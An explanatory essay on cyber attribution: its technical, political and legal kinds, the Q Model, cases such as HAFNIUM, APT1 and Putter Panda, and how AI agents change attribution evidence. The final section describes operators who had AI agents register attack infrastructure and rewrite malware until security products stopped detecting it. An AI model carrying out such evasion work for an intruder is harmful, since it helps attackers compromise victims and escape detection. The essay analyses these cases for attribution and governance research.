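# Cyber attribution research and its influence on accountability and compliance in AI governance

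## What it means to attribute a cyber operation

Cyber attribution means establishing who carried out a hostile act against a computer system and who is responsible for it. Security companies, intelligence agencies, prosecutors and foreign ministries all do some of it, each with its own evidence and purposes. Since about 2010, scholars have debated whether it is fundamentally a technical, political or legal problem. The debate now matters for the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), where regulators and governments also need to know who caused a harm and whether a party has kept its commitments.

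### One intrusion, three questions

In early March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that a group it called HAFNIUM was breaking into Exchange Server, the software many organisations use to run their own email. The intruders exploited flaws that had no patch yet and left behind web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server remotely. According to the White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021), they compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks worldwide.

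Microsoft reported that HAFNIUM worked mainly from leased virtual private servers in the United States, which are rented shares of computers in data centres. An investigator who stopped at identifying these machines would have an American address and a hosting company whose only visible role was to rent out a server.

Identifying the person who carried out the intrusions is a matter for a federal court in Houston. *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that Xu Zewei, a 34-year-old Chinese national, broke into Exchange servers with Zhang Yu, who remains at large. Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025. He denies any involvement and says the arrest is a case of mistaken identity (The Record, *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*). He was extradited in April 2026 and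 pleaded not guilty (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). His defence relies on the difference between identifying a machine and identifying a person, since the police could have the wrong man even if the rented servers are the ones HAFNIUM used.

Attributing an operation also means establishing who must answer for it. Prosecutors allege that Xu worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock Network, and that officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau, part of China's Ministry of State Security, directed his hacking. In late February 2021, they say, Xu told one officer about his successful intrusions, and the officer sent him to a second officer for a list of others. Proof of such exchanges would tie the operation to the ministry. But the U.S. Department of Justice also describes a network of contractors who break into systems widely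 for profit and sell to third parties whatever the government does not want. The White House likewise accused hackers with a history of working for the ministry of running ransomware and extortion schemes for their own gain. So even firmly identifying the operator would not establish whether he carried out each intrusion for the state or for himself.

Different institutions can answer these questions, and in any order. In July 2021 the United States attributed the Exchange intrusions "with a high degree of confidence" to actors affiliated with the ministry, but American prosecutors obtained a warrant for Xu only in November 2023, more than two years later. The EU and its member states were less specific. In a declaration that the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduced in *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021), they assessed that the activity came "from the territory of China", which gives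 a location but does not identify who was behind it.

Clark and Landau (2011), in *Untangling Attribution*, helped give this distinction its standard form. They argued that "the attribution problem" was really several problems. They sorted the possible answers into the machine, the person, and the aggregate identity, such as a state, and tied each to a use. A company whose website is overwhelmed by junk traffic needs the addresses of the attacking machines quickly, and can tolerate some mistakes, since an innocent user blocked in error loses access for a few minutes. A prosecutor needs to identify a person, whereas a military planner needs to know which state or group to respond to and has little use for an individual's name.

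Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, keeps the categories of machine and person and renames the last category the "ultimately responsible party", meaning whoever is to blame for the operation, who may not be the person who carried it out. Lin illustrates the difference with an invented case in which the reader knows all the facts. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco from a keyboard in Greece. His traffic arrives from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84. The head of the crime group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained of problems with some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, though neither man mentioned hacking.

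Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for holding Greece, China, the crime group or Russia responsible. The facts are known, but there is no agreed rule for assigning blame from them, so more forensic work would not help. Such a rule exists for warships: if a naval vessel fires a missile, other states hold its government responsible unless that government can show that the captain acted without authorisation. In Lin's view, it is unclear how such conventions apply to hackers, so the choice depends on legal, policy and political judgement.

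In practice, evidence about one question often helps answer the next. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a group it called APT1. Its analysts traced intrusion traffic to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and found that most of the remote connections used a Chinese keyboard setting. They built profiles of several operators, though they were much less sure of the real names. To identify the responsible party, they also needed non-technical evidence. Unit 61398 of the Chinese army was in the same area and had a similar mission and resources, and the industries under attack were ones that China had marked as strategic. Mandiant declared high confidence but conceded that another well-resourced organisation might have done the same work just outside the unit's gates.

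### Kinds of attribution, and what attribution is not

*Technical attribution* uses forensic evidence to link an operation to machines, tools, accounts and operators. Microsoft's work on the HAFNIUM servers is an example. *Political attribution* is a government's decision to hold an actor responsible, and its choice of whether and how to say so. *Public attribution* is openly naming the party held responsible, with or without evidence. A government can keep a political attribution private, and a company such as Mandiant can make a public attribution without government backing.

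*Legal attribution* has a narrower meaning than the phrase suggests. It means treating conduct as the act of a state under the law of state responsibility, the international rules that determine, among other things, when a hired hacker's conduct counts as the state's own. In its July 2021 statement, the White House criticised irresponsible behaviour and conduct at odds with China's commitments, but made no finding under those rules. The Houston case applies American criminal law to individuals, and a conviction would not in itself make China responsible under international law.

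Technical attribution has advanced without similar progress in the other kinds. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues (2018), in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, argue that technology can establish only technical attribution, and that a decision to blame and sanction someone needs a separate, non-technical process. Banks (2019), in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, reports that the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to identify the machines behind an intrusion, but identifying the people, organisations or states that are legally responsible remains hard.

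Attribution is also easy to confuse with related tasks. One is *detection*, which comes first and involves noticing that something has gone wrong, then deciding whether it was an accident or an attack. Lin gives the example of an employee, Bill, whose spreadsheet disappears from his computer. Network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before. At that point nobody knows whether Susan forgot, lied, was tricked or had her account stolen, or whether there was an attack at all.

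*Verification* is checking whether a party's conduct matches a rule or its own declaration. The party is usually known from the start, unlike in attribution, where investigators try to identify who was responsible for a known act.

*Accountability* means that an actor has to answer for its conduct and face consequences. In *Understanding transnational attribution*, Kuerbis, Badiei and colleagues describe attribution as important because it contributes to accountability, which is a weaker claim than saying that attribution produces accountability. They note that private firms supply much of the technical evidence but cannot enforce consequences. Punishment is one possible consequence, and it requires a separate decision. When the United States named China's Ministry of State Security over the Microsoft Exchange hack, it said it had raised the matter with senior Chinese officials but announced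 no sanctions in the same statement.

Some useful responses need very little attribution. In April 2021, three months before that statement, the Justice Department announced a court-authorised operation to clean hundreds of American computers that HAFNIUM had left vulnerable. The operation only required knowing which machines were infected.

### Why the internet made it hard

Data crosses the internet in packets, small units that each carry a source address and a destination address. Routers, the computers that forward packets, use only the destination, so a sender can forge the source. Clark and Landau thought early discussions exaggerated this problem. An attacker can use a forged address to flood a target with traffic, but a thief who wants to steal files needs a genuine address to receive the replies.

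Relayed traffic is a much more serious obstacle. In what Clark and Landau call a multi-stage attack, the intruder at computer A breaks into B, uses B to break into C, and attacks D from there. Investigators at D see the address of C, whose owner is usually a victim too. They need records from C to trace the attack to B, and records from B to trace it to A. Each step can fail, because an internet provider may have deleted its logs or may have many customers sharing one address. The intruder may also have rented a server, as HAFNIUM did, or used Tor, which hides the origin of traffic by encrypting it and passing it through relays around the world.

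Each of these technical steps also raises legal issues when it crosses a border. If C is in Arkansas, American investigators can ask a judge for a warrant. If it is in Brazil, they may need Brazilian permission, and the evidence may be gone by the time they get it. Clark and Landau mention anecdotal evidence that attackers deliberately route their traffic through countries where vigorous investigation is unlikely. Economic espionage is also not a crime in much of the world, so a country may have no reason to help the United States pursue it.

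A complete trace can still end at a contractor, a criminal gang or a patriotic volunteer. States have reason to use such proxies to hide their own role, as the U.S. Department of Justice alleges China did with its network of companies. The degree of state involvement also varies. Lin's scale, adapted from one by the cyber conflict scholar Jason Healey, runs from a state that forbids hacking but cannot stop it, through states that tolerate, encourage or direct it, to a state whose own agencies carry it out.

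These difficulties led many early writers and officials to treat attribution as a nearly insoluble problem. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, observed in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not. He said that finding the attacker might take months, if it was possible at all. This was a worry because deterrence relies on an enemy's fear of retaliation, and nobody can retaliate against an unknown party. In the same year Mike McConnell, a former director of the National Security Agency, called for rebuilding the internet so that officials could establish within milliseconds who did what, and from where. Others asked why packets did not carry identifiers, as cars carry licence plates.

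Clark and Landau's case against the licence plate rests largely on the distinction between machine and person. An intruder who has taken over Karen's computer sends traffic that carries Karen's plate, so the scheme would identify the victims along the route and miss the attacker. Individual countries, some of them careless or hostile, would also have to issue the credentials, and a global system of identification would expose dissidents and America's own intelligence officers along with criminals. The argument against compulsory identification is strong, but it does not make tracing easy. Clark and Landau named multi-stage attacks as the problem that network researchers should work on, and said the main barriers to deterrence were jurisdictional and diplomatic.

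Official pessimism about attribution faded quickly, and by 2012 Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, was claiming significant advances and warning potential attackers that the United States could locate them. Lin thinks the older view is partly right, since forensic evidence from computers cannot by itself identify a person or a responsible party with high confidence. But investigators also have intercepted communications, human sources, records of earlier intrusions and the intruders' own mistakes. An attacker therefore cannot count on staying hidden, and Lin thinks this risk makes deterrence possible. Before Lin wrote, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan had gone further and argued that attribution is what states make of it.

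### The same questions about AI

AI governance involves AI agents, compute and training runs. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers and command lines. Compute means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the processing done on those chips. A training run is the process that produces a model. During the run, a developer adjusts the model's internal settings using large amounts of data, sometimes on thousands of chips for weeks.

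When an AI agent breaks into a network or causes other harm, someone has to establish who set it to work and who is accountable for the result. The computer that ran the agent, the person who instructed it and the organisation behind that person may be in different countries, and the developer of the underlying model may also be to blame.

If states agreed to limit large training runs, they would also need to attribute violations. A forbidden run might take place on chips rented in a third country in a front company's name, and the other parties to the agreement would have to work out whose it was.

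Developers also make claims about their own models, such as how much compute a training run used, which safety tests they ran, and what safeguards are in place. Everyone knows who made these claims, and the difficulty is verifying them without forcing the developer to reveal its secrets.

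## Rid and Buchanan's argument that attribution is what states make of it

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan were both at the Department of War Studies at King's College London when they wrote *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), the source of the slogan "attribution is what states make of it". The article came out online in December 2014 and in a 2015 issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. It describes the whole process of attribution, from the first forensic trace to the public statement, and argues that attribution depends on skill, organisation and politics as well as technology. Rid lists briefings on the article at the US Department of Defense and at a Chinese army workshop in Beijing, and a Chinese translation by a government-affiliated body.

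### Three assumptions

Rid and Buchanan argue that three assumptions dominated the debate. Many writers treated attribution as a technical problem that the internet's design had made almost intractable. They thought only a redesign, such as the one McConnell proposed in 2010, could fully solve it. They also treated each case as either solved or unsolved, depending on whether the trail led to the culprit or ended at a forged address or a tampered log. Finally, they assumed that evidence was easy to understand once found, so they paid little attention to how investigators interpret it and explain it to others.

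Rid and Buchanan consider these assumptions limited rather than wrong. They point out that two influential guides to analysing intrusions, the Diamond Model and the Kill Chain, do not cover how to explain results to non-technical people. They are less fair to Clark and Landau, whom they cite for the view that the attribution problem cannot be solved, even though Clark and Landau had divided it into several problems.

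Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a matter of degree. Investigators try to reduce their uncertainty about several questions, and they can be almost sure of one answer while still guessing at another.

### The Q Model

The article arranges these questions in a diagram called the Q Model, where the Q stands mainly for "questions". Rid and Buchanan chose a map rather than a flowchart or checklist because the investigators they consulted all distrusted fixed procedures. The map has technical, operational and strategic levels, and communication forms the tail of the Q.

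On the technical level, investigators ask *how* the intrusion happened, including how the intruders got in, which machines and code they used, what they searched for and what mistakes they made. Most investigations start at this level, when a scan turns up a known malicious program or a computer behaves oddly. Some start at a higher level, when an intelligence source warns of an operation before any technician notices it.

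The operational level concerns *what* the operation was, meaning its overall design and the profile of the people behind it. Analysts combine the forensic findings with other information and develop competing explanations. Rid and Buchanan's main example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Its makers used four or five previously unreported software flaws, knew the motors at Natanz in detail, and would have needed centrifuges of the same Iranian model for testing. No private group and few governments could have done all of this. The analysis therefore leaves a short list of suspects, though it does not identify the culprit.

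Analysts at this level also ask whether an intrusion is part of something larger. In 2011 intruders breached the security company RSA and compromised SecurID, a product that governments and businesses used to control access to their systems. A later intrusion at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin reportedly relied on that compromise, so anyone who studied only the RSA breach would have missed much of its purpose.

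At the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders ask who was responsible and why. They also test the conclusions they receive, and if the stakes are high enough they can have a separate team repeat the investigation. Damage is evidence of intent, since a saboteur wants to cause harm while a spy usually avoids it to stay unnoticed. It also affects how much effort a government makes, and it may never properly investigate a breach with no obvious damage.

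Attribution tends to become less certain as it moves from technical questions to strategic ones. Investigators can often establish from files and logs how an intruder entered a network, but they have to infer the motive. In Rid and Buchanan's example, a cyber attack that causes a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance. More forensic detail might not show which, because code rarely contains information about its user's motives. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* applies this point to deterrence. Even when a government knows who carried out an attack, the indirect effects and multiple purposes of cyber operations make it hard to judge how culpable the attacker is.

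Analysts fill some of the gaps in the evidence with their expectations. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that a few Shia activists in Saudi Arabia carried out the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The investigators might assume that Iran had directed them, even without evidence of instructions from Tehran.

Investigators can reduce this kind of uncertainty with a wider *aperture*, intelligence officers' term for the range of intelligence sources available for one case. A wider aperture helps only a little with technical questions, where the traces of a single intrusion contain limited context. It helps much more with questions of responsibility and motive, which an intercepted call between the people who ordered the operation might answer directly. Rid and Buchanan consider this one of the strongest reasons that states with capable intelligence agencies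 are better at attribution than even the best companies.

### Moonlight Maze and Putter Panda

Rid and Buchanan's example of a wide aperture is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions, discovered in 1998, into the US Department of Defense, NASA, other agencies, defence contractors and universities. The spies took material ranging from helmet designs to atmospheric data. The FBI's investigators initially could not cope, and in early 1999 the Defense Department began to help. The intelligence staff of its task force on network defence started with the FBI's forensic data, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also went back through overhead images of suspected buildings to look for recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

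The account relies on interviews with former members of the two investigations. It supports the claim that forensic evidence alone was not enough, but it does not show which of the other sources were decisive or how strong they were.

The Putter Panda case is easier to check because CrowdStrike, a private American security firm, published its reasoning. CrowdStrike used this name for a group that targeted the American defence industry and European satellite and aerospace companies. Its *Putter Panda* report says the company had tracked the group since 2012 and documented activity going back to 2007. In June 2014, CrowdStrike's *Hat-tribution to PLA Unit 61486* explained how its researchers had linked the group to a unit of the Chinese army.

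They began with the domains that the group's malware contacted for instructions. Someone using the handle "cpyy" had registered several of them. The registration record for another domain, cpyy.net, gave the name Chen Ping, whose initials match the first two letters of the handle. On a blog with a similar handle, the owner said he was born in 1979 and listed his occupation as "military/police". An online photo collection had albums called "dormitory" and "office". One picture showed two hats that looked like those of Chinese army officers, and others showed a building with large satellite dishes outside.

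The researchers located the building using the record for another domain the group controlled, which contained a street address in Shanghai. Satellite images of that area showed dishes arranged as in the photographs. CrowdStrike identified the site as the headquarters of Unit 61486, which supports China's space surveillance network, a mission that fitted the group's interest in satellite companies.

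The case also shows why individuals matter more in cyber attribution than in conventional conflict. Syria could recognise Israeli F-15s from their type and flight path without knowing who the pilots were. Hackers have no markings or uniforms, so investigators may have to identify one person first and then trace that person to an organisation.

Several kinds of evidence point to the same unit, which makes coincidence unlikely, but none places Chen at a keyboard during an intrusion. CrowdStrike conceded that it had no "smoking keyboards" in its unclassified material, and described Chen only as "likely" to have been an army employee. Rid and Buchanan found the evidence convincing, but reported that the rival firms FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas.

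### Publication and the intruders' response

Senior officials see a small part of an investigation and the public sees less, but both judge the whole investigation by what they see. Rid and Buchanan therefore count communication as part of attribution, and want agencies to publish more than they usually do. They accept that publication can expose secret sources and methods, but think it makes an attribution more credible, improves the analysis and helps other organisations defend themselves.

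Rid and Buchanan compare two American statements. In a speech in October 2012, Panetta described Shamoon, the virus that had disabled 30,000 workstations at Aramco. A few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, although he had given no evidence connecting Iran to the attack. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers from Unit 61398, the subject of Mandiant's APT1 report. Prosecutors described six victims, which files the intruders took and when. Rid and Buchanan think this detail strengthened the government's case, even though prosecutors disclosed less forensic evidence than Mandiant had.

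Publishing an attribution can improve the analysis because outsiders add to it. After Stuxnet became public, companies and research institutes studied different parts of the code and produced a series of detailed reports. Rid and Buchanan conclude that an attribution enters a new stage when it becomes public, and that its authors should be ready to revise it. They also want those authors to state how probable their conclusions are, as intelligence analysts do.

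Intruders respond to publicity too. When Kaspersky exposed Careto, a Spanish-language espionage operation, in February 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. The operators of another campaign, NetTraveler, moved their servers to Hong Kong and carried on. MiniDuke and Icefog disappeared after Kaspersky exposed them in 2013 without naming a suspect or even a country. Their operators were probably reacting to the loss of their cover and equipment, since nobody had blamed them.

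Rid and Buchanan suggest that the way an operation shuts down can be a clue to who ran it. A slow shutdown might mean that a large bureaucracy had to approve it. Such inferences are fragile, as their two accounts of Flame, another espionage operation, show. In one passage, the operators take nearly two weeks to shut down after Kaspersky's report of May 2012. In another, they start dismantling their servers two weeks before the report, perhaps because of a warning. The operators would seem slow on the first account but unusually skilled on the second.

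The reaction to Mandiant's APT1 report is the best documented. After Mandiant published it on 18 February 2013, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly day 160. Essner (2014) describes the first day in *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World*, a Mandiant presentation. Mandiant released the report at ten in the evening, with more than 3,000 technical indicators that defenders could use to find the group. The next day the intruders took domains out of use, changed registration records, removed tools from victims' computers and installed new back doors.

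The timing alone could mislead because the report came out around the Chinese New Year holiday, so Mandiant compared 2013 with the three previous years. According to a passage reproduced in SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014), APT1 and a second group, APT12, both returned to normal operations later than usual. APT12, which reporters had linked to a break-in at the New York Times that became public in January 2013, took about 150 days to return.

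Essner reports that all the groups eventually returned to their normal level of activity, with the same targets and methods. They had changed only the parts of their operations that Mandiant had disclosed, and the changes made them harder to detect. Mandiant had also hoped to learn whether exposure could lead to a diplomatic solution. It concluded that exposure had not done so by then, according to The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014). The intruders lost some months and a good deal of equipment because of the exposure, but there is no sign that it changed China's policy.

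Essner goes further, arguing that all the suspected Chinese groups reacted in coordination, and that this shows central control and confirms Mandiant's attribution. But CRN's *Mandiant* quotes an earlier company statement that the report had not directly affected the other groups. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and in both Mandiant was assessing the effects of its own work, so the coordinated reaction is weak support for the attribution.

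### Resources, time and the adversary's skill

Rid and Buchanan concede three limits on the quality of attribution. Attribution requires people with scarce forensic skills and experience of complex operations. It takes time, and a political crisis may develop faster than the investigation. It also depends on the adversary, because a careful intruder leaves fewer traces.

Mandiant's work on China shows the effect of time and effort on attribution. In January 2010, Mandiant thought the Chinese government might be authorising the intrusions but saw "no way to determine the extent of its involvement". In *APT1* (2013), the company said it now had the evidence to change that assessment. This had taken three years, far longer than a government could wait during a crisis.

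Skilled adversaries pose the most awkward problem for the article's optimism. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that the most convincing published evidence came from operators who made a mistake or did not think about the traces they left. They take comfort in their claim that adversaries "reliably make mistakes", but published cases cannot establish this. Investigators write about the intruders they have caught, and an intruder who made no mistakes might never appear in their reports.

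### Three readings of the slogan

"Attribution is what states make of it" could mean that the *quality* of an attribution depends on the effort states put into it. The text supports this reading best. Near the end of the article, Rid and Buchanan repeat the slogan and explain that states make attribution what it is by investing time, money and political capital, and by trying to outcompete their adversaries. The three limits fit this reading, as does the claim that governments spend more on more damaging cases.

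The slogan could also mean that governments decide when the evidence is good enough. Rid and Buchanan support this reading too when they write that governments "get to decide when attribution is good enough for action". States describe their own practice in similar terms. In a collection of national positions by CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre in Estonia, one government calls attribution "a national political decision" based on technical and legal considerations. In the same collection, Australia says that it relies on its law enforcement and intelligence agencies and consults its international partners, and it lists the legal conditions under which an activity counts as a state's own. A government may be free to choose when to make an accusation, but the accusation can still be wrong in law or in fact.

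The most radical reading is that a state's responsibility for an operation consists in other states treating it as responsible. The wording invites this reading because it echoes Wendt's *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, a famous 1992 article in international relations. Neorealists, who explain international politics by the structure of the international system, held that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, forces each state to rely on itself. Wendt replied that self-help and power politics come from how states interact, not from anarchy itself, so states could in principle produce a different kind of anarchy.

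Rid and Buchanan do not cite Wendt, and most of their argument conflicts with the idea that attribution is what states make of it. They describe attribution as matching an offender to an offence and as reducing uncertainty, which assumes that there is a correct answer. They worry about bias because it leads to mistakes. If Saudi investigators blamed Iran for something local activists had done on their own, the attribution would be false even if every other government accepted it.

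Constructivism, the school associated with Wendt, is more prominent in the work of Amir Lupovici, whom Rid and Buchanan cite in a footnote. Lupovici (2016) argues in *The "attribution problem" and the social construction of "violence"* that technical obstacles alone do not determine whether cyber deterrence fails. Their effects depend on social context and norms, including norms about anonymity and about what counts as violence. Tel Aviv University's *Violence and the (Social) Construction of Cyber Deterrence*, which describes a related research project, identifies as a key question whether people regard cyber operations as a means of violence at all. This constructivist argument concerns how states respond to an attack and to uncertainty over its source, and it does not imply that their beliefs determine who carried it out.

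The constitutive reading is more plausible if it is limited to responsibility. Who typed the commands does not depend on anyone's agreement, but whether a government must answer for a contractor who typed them depends partly on rules that states have accepted, as with Lin's example of the warship and its captain. Later work on public accusation also gives shared beliefs a role. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, notes that exposure has political effects only when people collectively recognise that something has been exposed, and *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* argues that repeated official accusations can gradually shape international norms. These arguments build more on the wording of Rid and Buchanan's slogan than on their argument.

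### Objections

Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that almost all the evidence in their article comes from reports by security companies. Egloff (2020), in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, explains that what these companies see is limited by the products they sell and the markets they serve. They then choose which groups to investigate and which findings to publish. Most of these companies are in Western countries, and they rarely expose Western operations. They also have commercial reasons to publish. In Dark Reading's *Putter Panda*, CrowdStrike said that its paying subscribers had already had the report for some time.

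The sample is less one-sided than this might suggest. It includes Stuxnet, which the former American official Richard Clarke thought felt like something Washington lawyers had supervised. Rid and Buchanan also interviewed government investigators, and admit that much of the most significant work remains classified. They need a representative sample to support their claims about how often attribution succeeds and how reliably intruders make mistakes, but not to support their general description of the process, in which uncertainty varies from one question to the next.

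Rid and Buchanan's claim that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty is also hard to reconcile with their reliance on companies, which they say produce the most useful public reports. CrowdStrike and Mandiant each traced a group to a particular unit of the Chinese army, and as far as their reports show, neither used secret intelligence.

The claim's best defence is that it covers only the hardest cases and the highest levels of certainty. Neither CrowdStrike nor Mandiant reached that standard, since CrowdStrike admitted a gap in its evidence and Mandiant had not ruled out a different organisation. Still, outsiders cannot easily test a claim about evidence that governments keep secret, and Moonlight Maze, the article's main example, was more than fifteen years old when the article appeared. If the claim is true, it applies to only a few states. Rid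 and Buchanan tie success to technical strength and a large pool of talent, so most countries would have to rely on a few well-equipped allies or private companies for attribution.

The slogan could also excuse weak evidence. If governments decide when an attribution is good enough, a government that wants to blame an enemy can declare that it is. Rid and Buchanan's article appeared online four days after the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, an accusation that many security specialists doubted. Two weeks later, Schneier (2015) posted the abstract on his blog in *Attributing Cyberattacks*, and one reader commented that "successful attribution" was not the same as accurate attribution.

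Rid and Buchanan warn that poor attribution damages a state's credibility, and they ask leaders to challenge their analysts and look for other explanations. But a government applies most of these safeguards to itself, and the Q Model gives outsiders no way to tell whether it has done so. Rid and Buchanan also do not say how much evidence should be enough.

Later writers have looked for checks outside government. *Cyber Attrition* calls for new institutions with procedures that would make attribution more than one country "pointing its finger at an adversary". Egloff wants governments to be more open about their methods, and universities to do independent research that could support or challenge official claims. Rid and Buchanan's own answer is publication, which helps only if governments release evidence about the culprit as well as details of the crime. In the 2014 indictment Rid and Buchanan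 praise, prosecutors described the thefts at length but disclosed little about how they identified the thieves.

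## Technical evidence, and what AI does to it

Investigators work out who was behind an intrusion mainly by comparing it with earlier ones. They compare the servers, the code, the victims, and the intruders' working hours, languages, mistakes and skill. Any of these clues can mislead, so investigators gain confidence when several independent clues agree. AI agents now do much of the work that used to leave these clues. This weakens some clues more than others, but it also creates new records that investigators can sometimes obtain.

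### How intrusions become a tracked actor

Analysts usually start an investigation with the traces of one intrusion rather than a suspect. These might include a malicious file, the domain it contacted and the account that registered the domain. They then look for other intrusions with the same features and group the matches into a cluster. A common feature is weak evidence of a link, since thousands of intruders use the same free tools, but a rare one, such as an encryption key found only in the malware on two victims' computers, may be enough to link two cases. Analysts give the cluster a provisional name and merge it with another if they come to think the same people are behind both. They may never connect it to an organisation or a government.

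The boundaries of a cluster are partly a matter of judgement. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic treated several sets of data thieves as affiliates of one criminal collective, ShinyHunters, because their approaches and aims matched, although each set seemed to have its own tools and working methods. Another company might reasonably have counted them as separate groups.

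The word "cluster" can also mean a looser grouping than a single tracked actor. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* puts seven incidents and three actors under one label because the attackers exploited similar weaknesses in login systems. Readers who took the label to mean one actor would be wrong, and such mistakes lead to others. If analysts treat two separate groups as one, a slip by one group that exposes its identity will seem to identify both.

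### Servers and code

Reused infrastructure suggests that the same people, or at least the same supplier, set up two operations. Anthropic used this kind of evidence to investigate a network of about 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Their operator had registered the domains from France within a ten-week period and hosted all the sites on shared infrastructure. Anthropic traced them to one account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

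A shared server can also connect unrelated people, because hosting companies rent the same machines to many customers and intruders break into machines that others have already compromised. Even a correct match may identify only a contractor. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a scanning platform and a traffic relay whose domains the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The contractors behind them worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Traffic through that relay would not reveal which client wanted a particular intrusion.

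AI agents make infrastructure easier to replace. In a Russian espionage case that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, automated workflows chose and registered domains, configured the servers that sent deceptive emails, and monitored for victims who fell for them. An operator who can replace infrastructure this easily has less reason to reuse it. But the operator of the fake news network also automated much of the work and still put every site in one place.

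Shared code is a similar clue. If two intrusions involve the same unusual malware, the same developer may have written it. But developers also sell and leak code, and other hackers copy it. AI weakens this clue further. The GTG-20006 operators had agents test their malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected, so successive versions may have less in common. Unconnected attackers also increasingly use the same public frameworks. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking criminal and a French-speaking political activist both had tools such as PentAGI, an open-source system for automated security testing, and saw no connection between the two people.

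Different attackers can produce similar code independently. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a published patch gives everyone the same starting point for writing one. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of two patches for the PHP programming language in October 2026. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Similar exploits in two intrusions may therefore mean only that two people gave a model the same patch.

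The instructions that operators write for their agents may be more distinctive. Anthropic found influence operations that reused doctrine files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Analysts could use such files to link operations, as they once did with shared malware, but most victims will never see the files.

### Hours, languages and mistakes

Timestamps on files and commands can show when intruders work. Activity that regularly runs from nine to six in one time zone, and drops on a country's holidays, hints at where they live. This is weak evidence, because Moscow shares a time zone with Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi, some hackers work at night, and anyone can change a computer's clock.

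AI agents can work at any hour, so commands sent at three in the morning no longer suggest that a person was awake. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, whose search for software flaws continued while its members were away. The group also ran thirteen agents that collected documents on a schedule. The times at which a person gives an agent new instructions probably still follow a human routine, but those times are mostly in the records of the agent or the model provider.

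Language traces include keyboard settings, file names and comments in code. They suggest which language someone understood, but that does not establish the person's nationality, let alone their employer. An intruder can also plant these traces as a false flag.

AI complicates the use of language as evidence of origin because a model can write in almost any major language. Models tend to comment code in the language of their instructions, however, so the comments may still reveal something about the user. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) treats Simplified Chinese comments in AI-generated code as a sign of the operator's origin. This reading is plausible because the group, Earth Krahang, was already known to be aligned with China. Without that context, the comments would be weaker evidence than comments typed by a person, since one line in a prompt can change their language.

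Operators' mistakes often provide the closest link to a person, as the registration records and photographs did in the Putter Panda case. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate, "frkoo", exposed a server's address, several access tokens for messaging bots and a proxy with its password written into the code. AI did not prevent these mistakes. It may even make them more likely, because one person can now run more systems than they can supervise or understand, but AI agents could also find and correct them.

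### Targets and skill

An attacker's choice of targets is a clue to motive. GTG-20006 attacked Ukrainian officials, European ministries and companies in the military drone supply chain, which fits Russian intelligence needs. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. But several states may want the same secrets, and criminals may steal them to sell.

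GTG-10007 is harder to interpret. Its automated workflows targeted foreign governments, while its members' hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. Two members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. An investigator might suspect a state operation after seeing only the foreign targets, or ordinary crime after seeing only the Chinese victims.

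Automation makes it easy to add targets, so a long list of scanned organisations is now weak evidence of what the operator wanted. However, Anthropic reports that people still choose targets and review what agents steal, so the files they chose to read or sell may still be useful evidence of the operator's aims.

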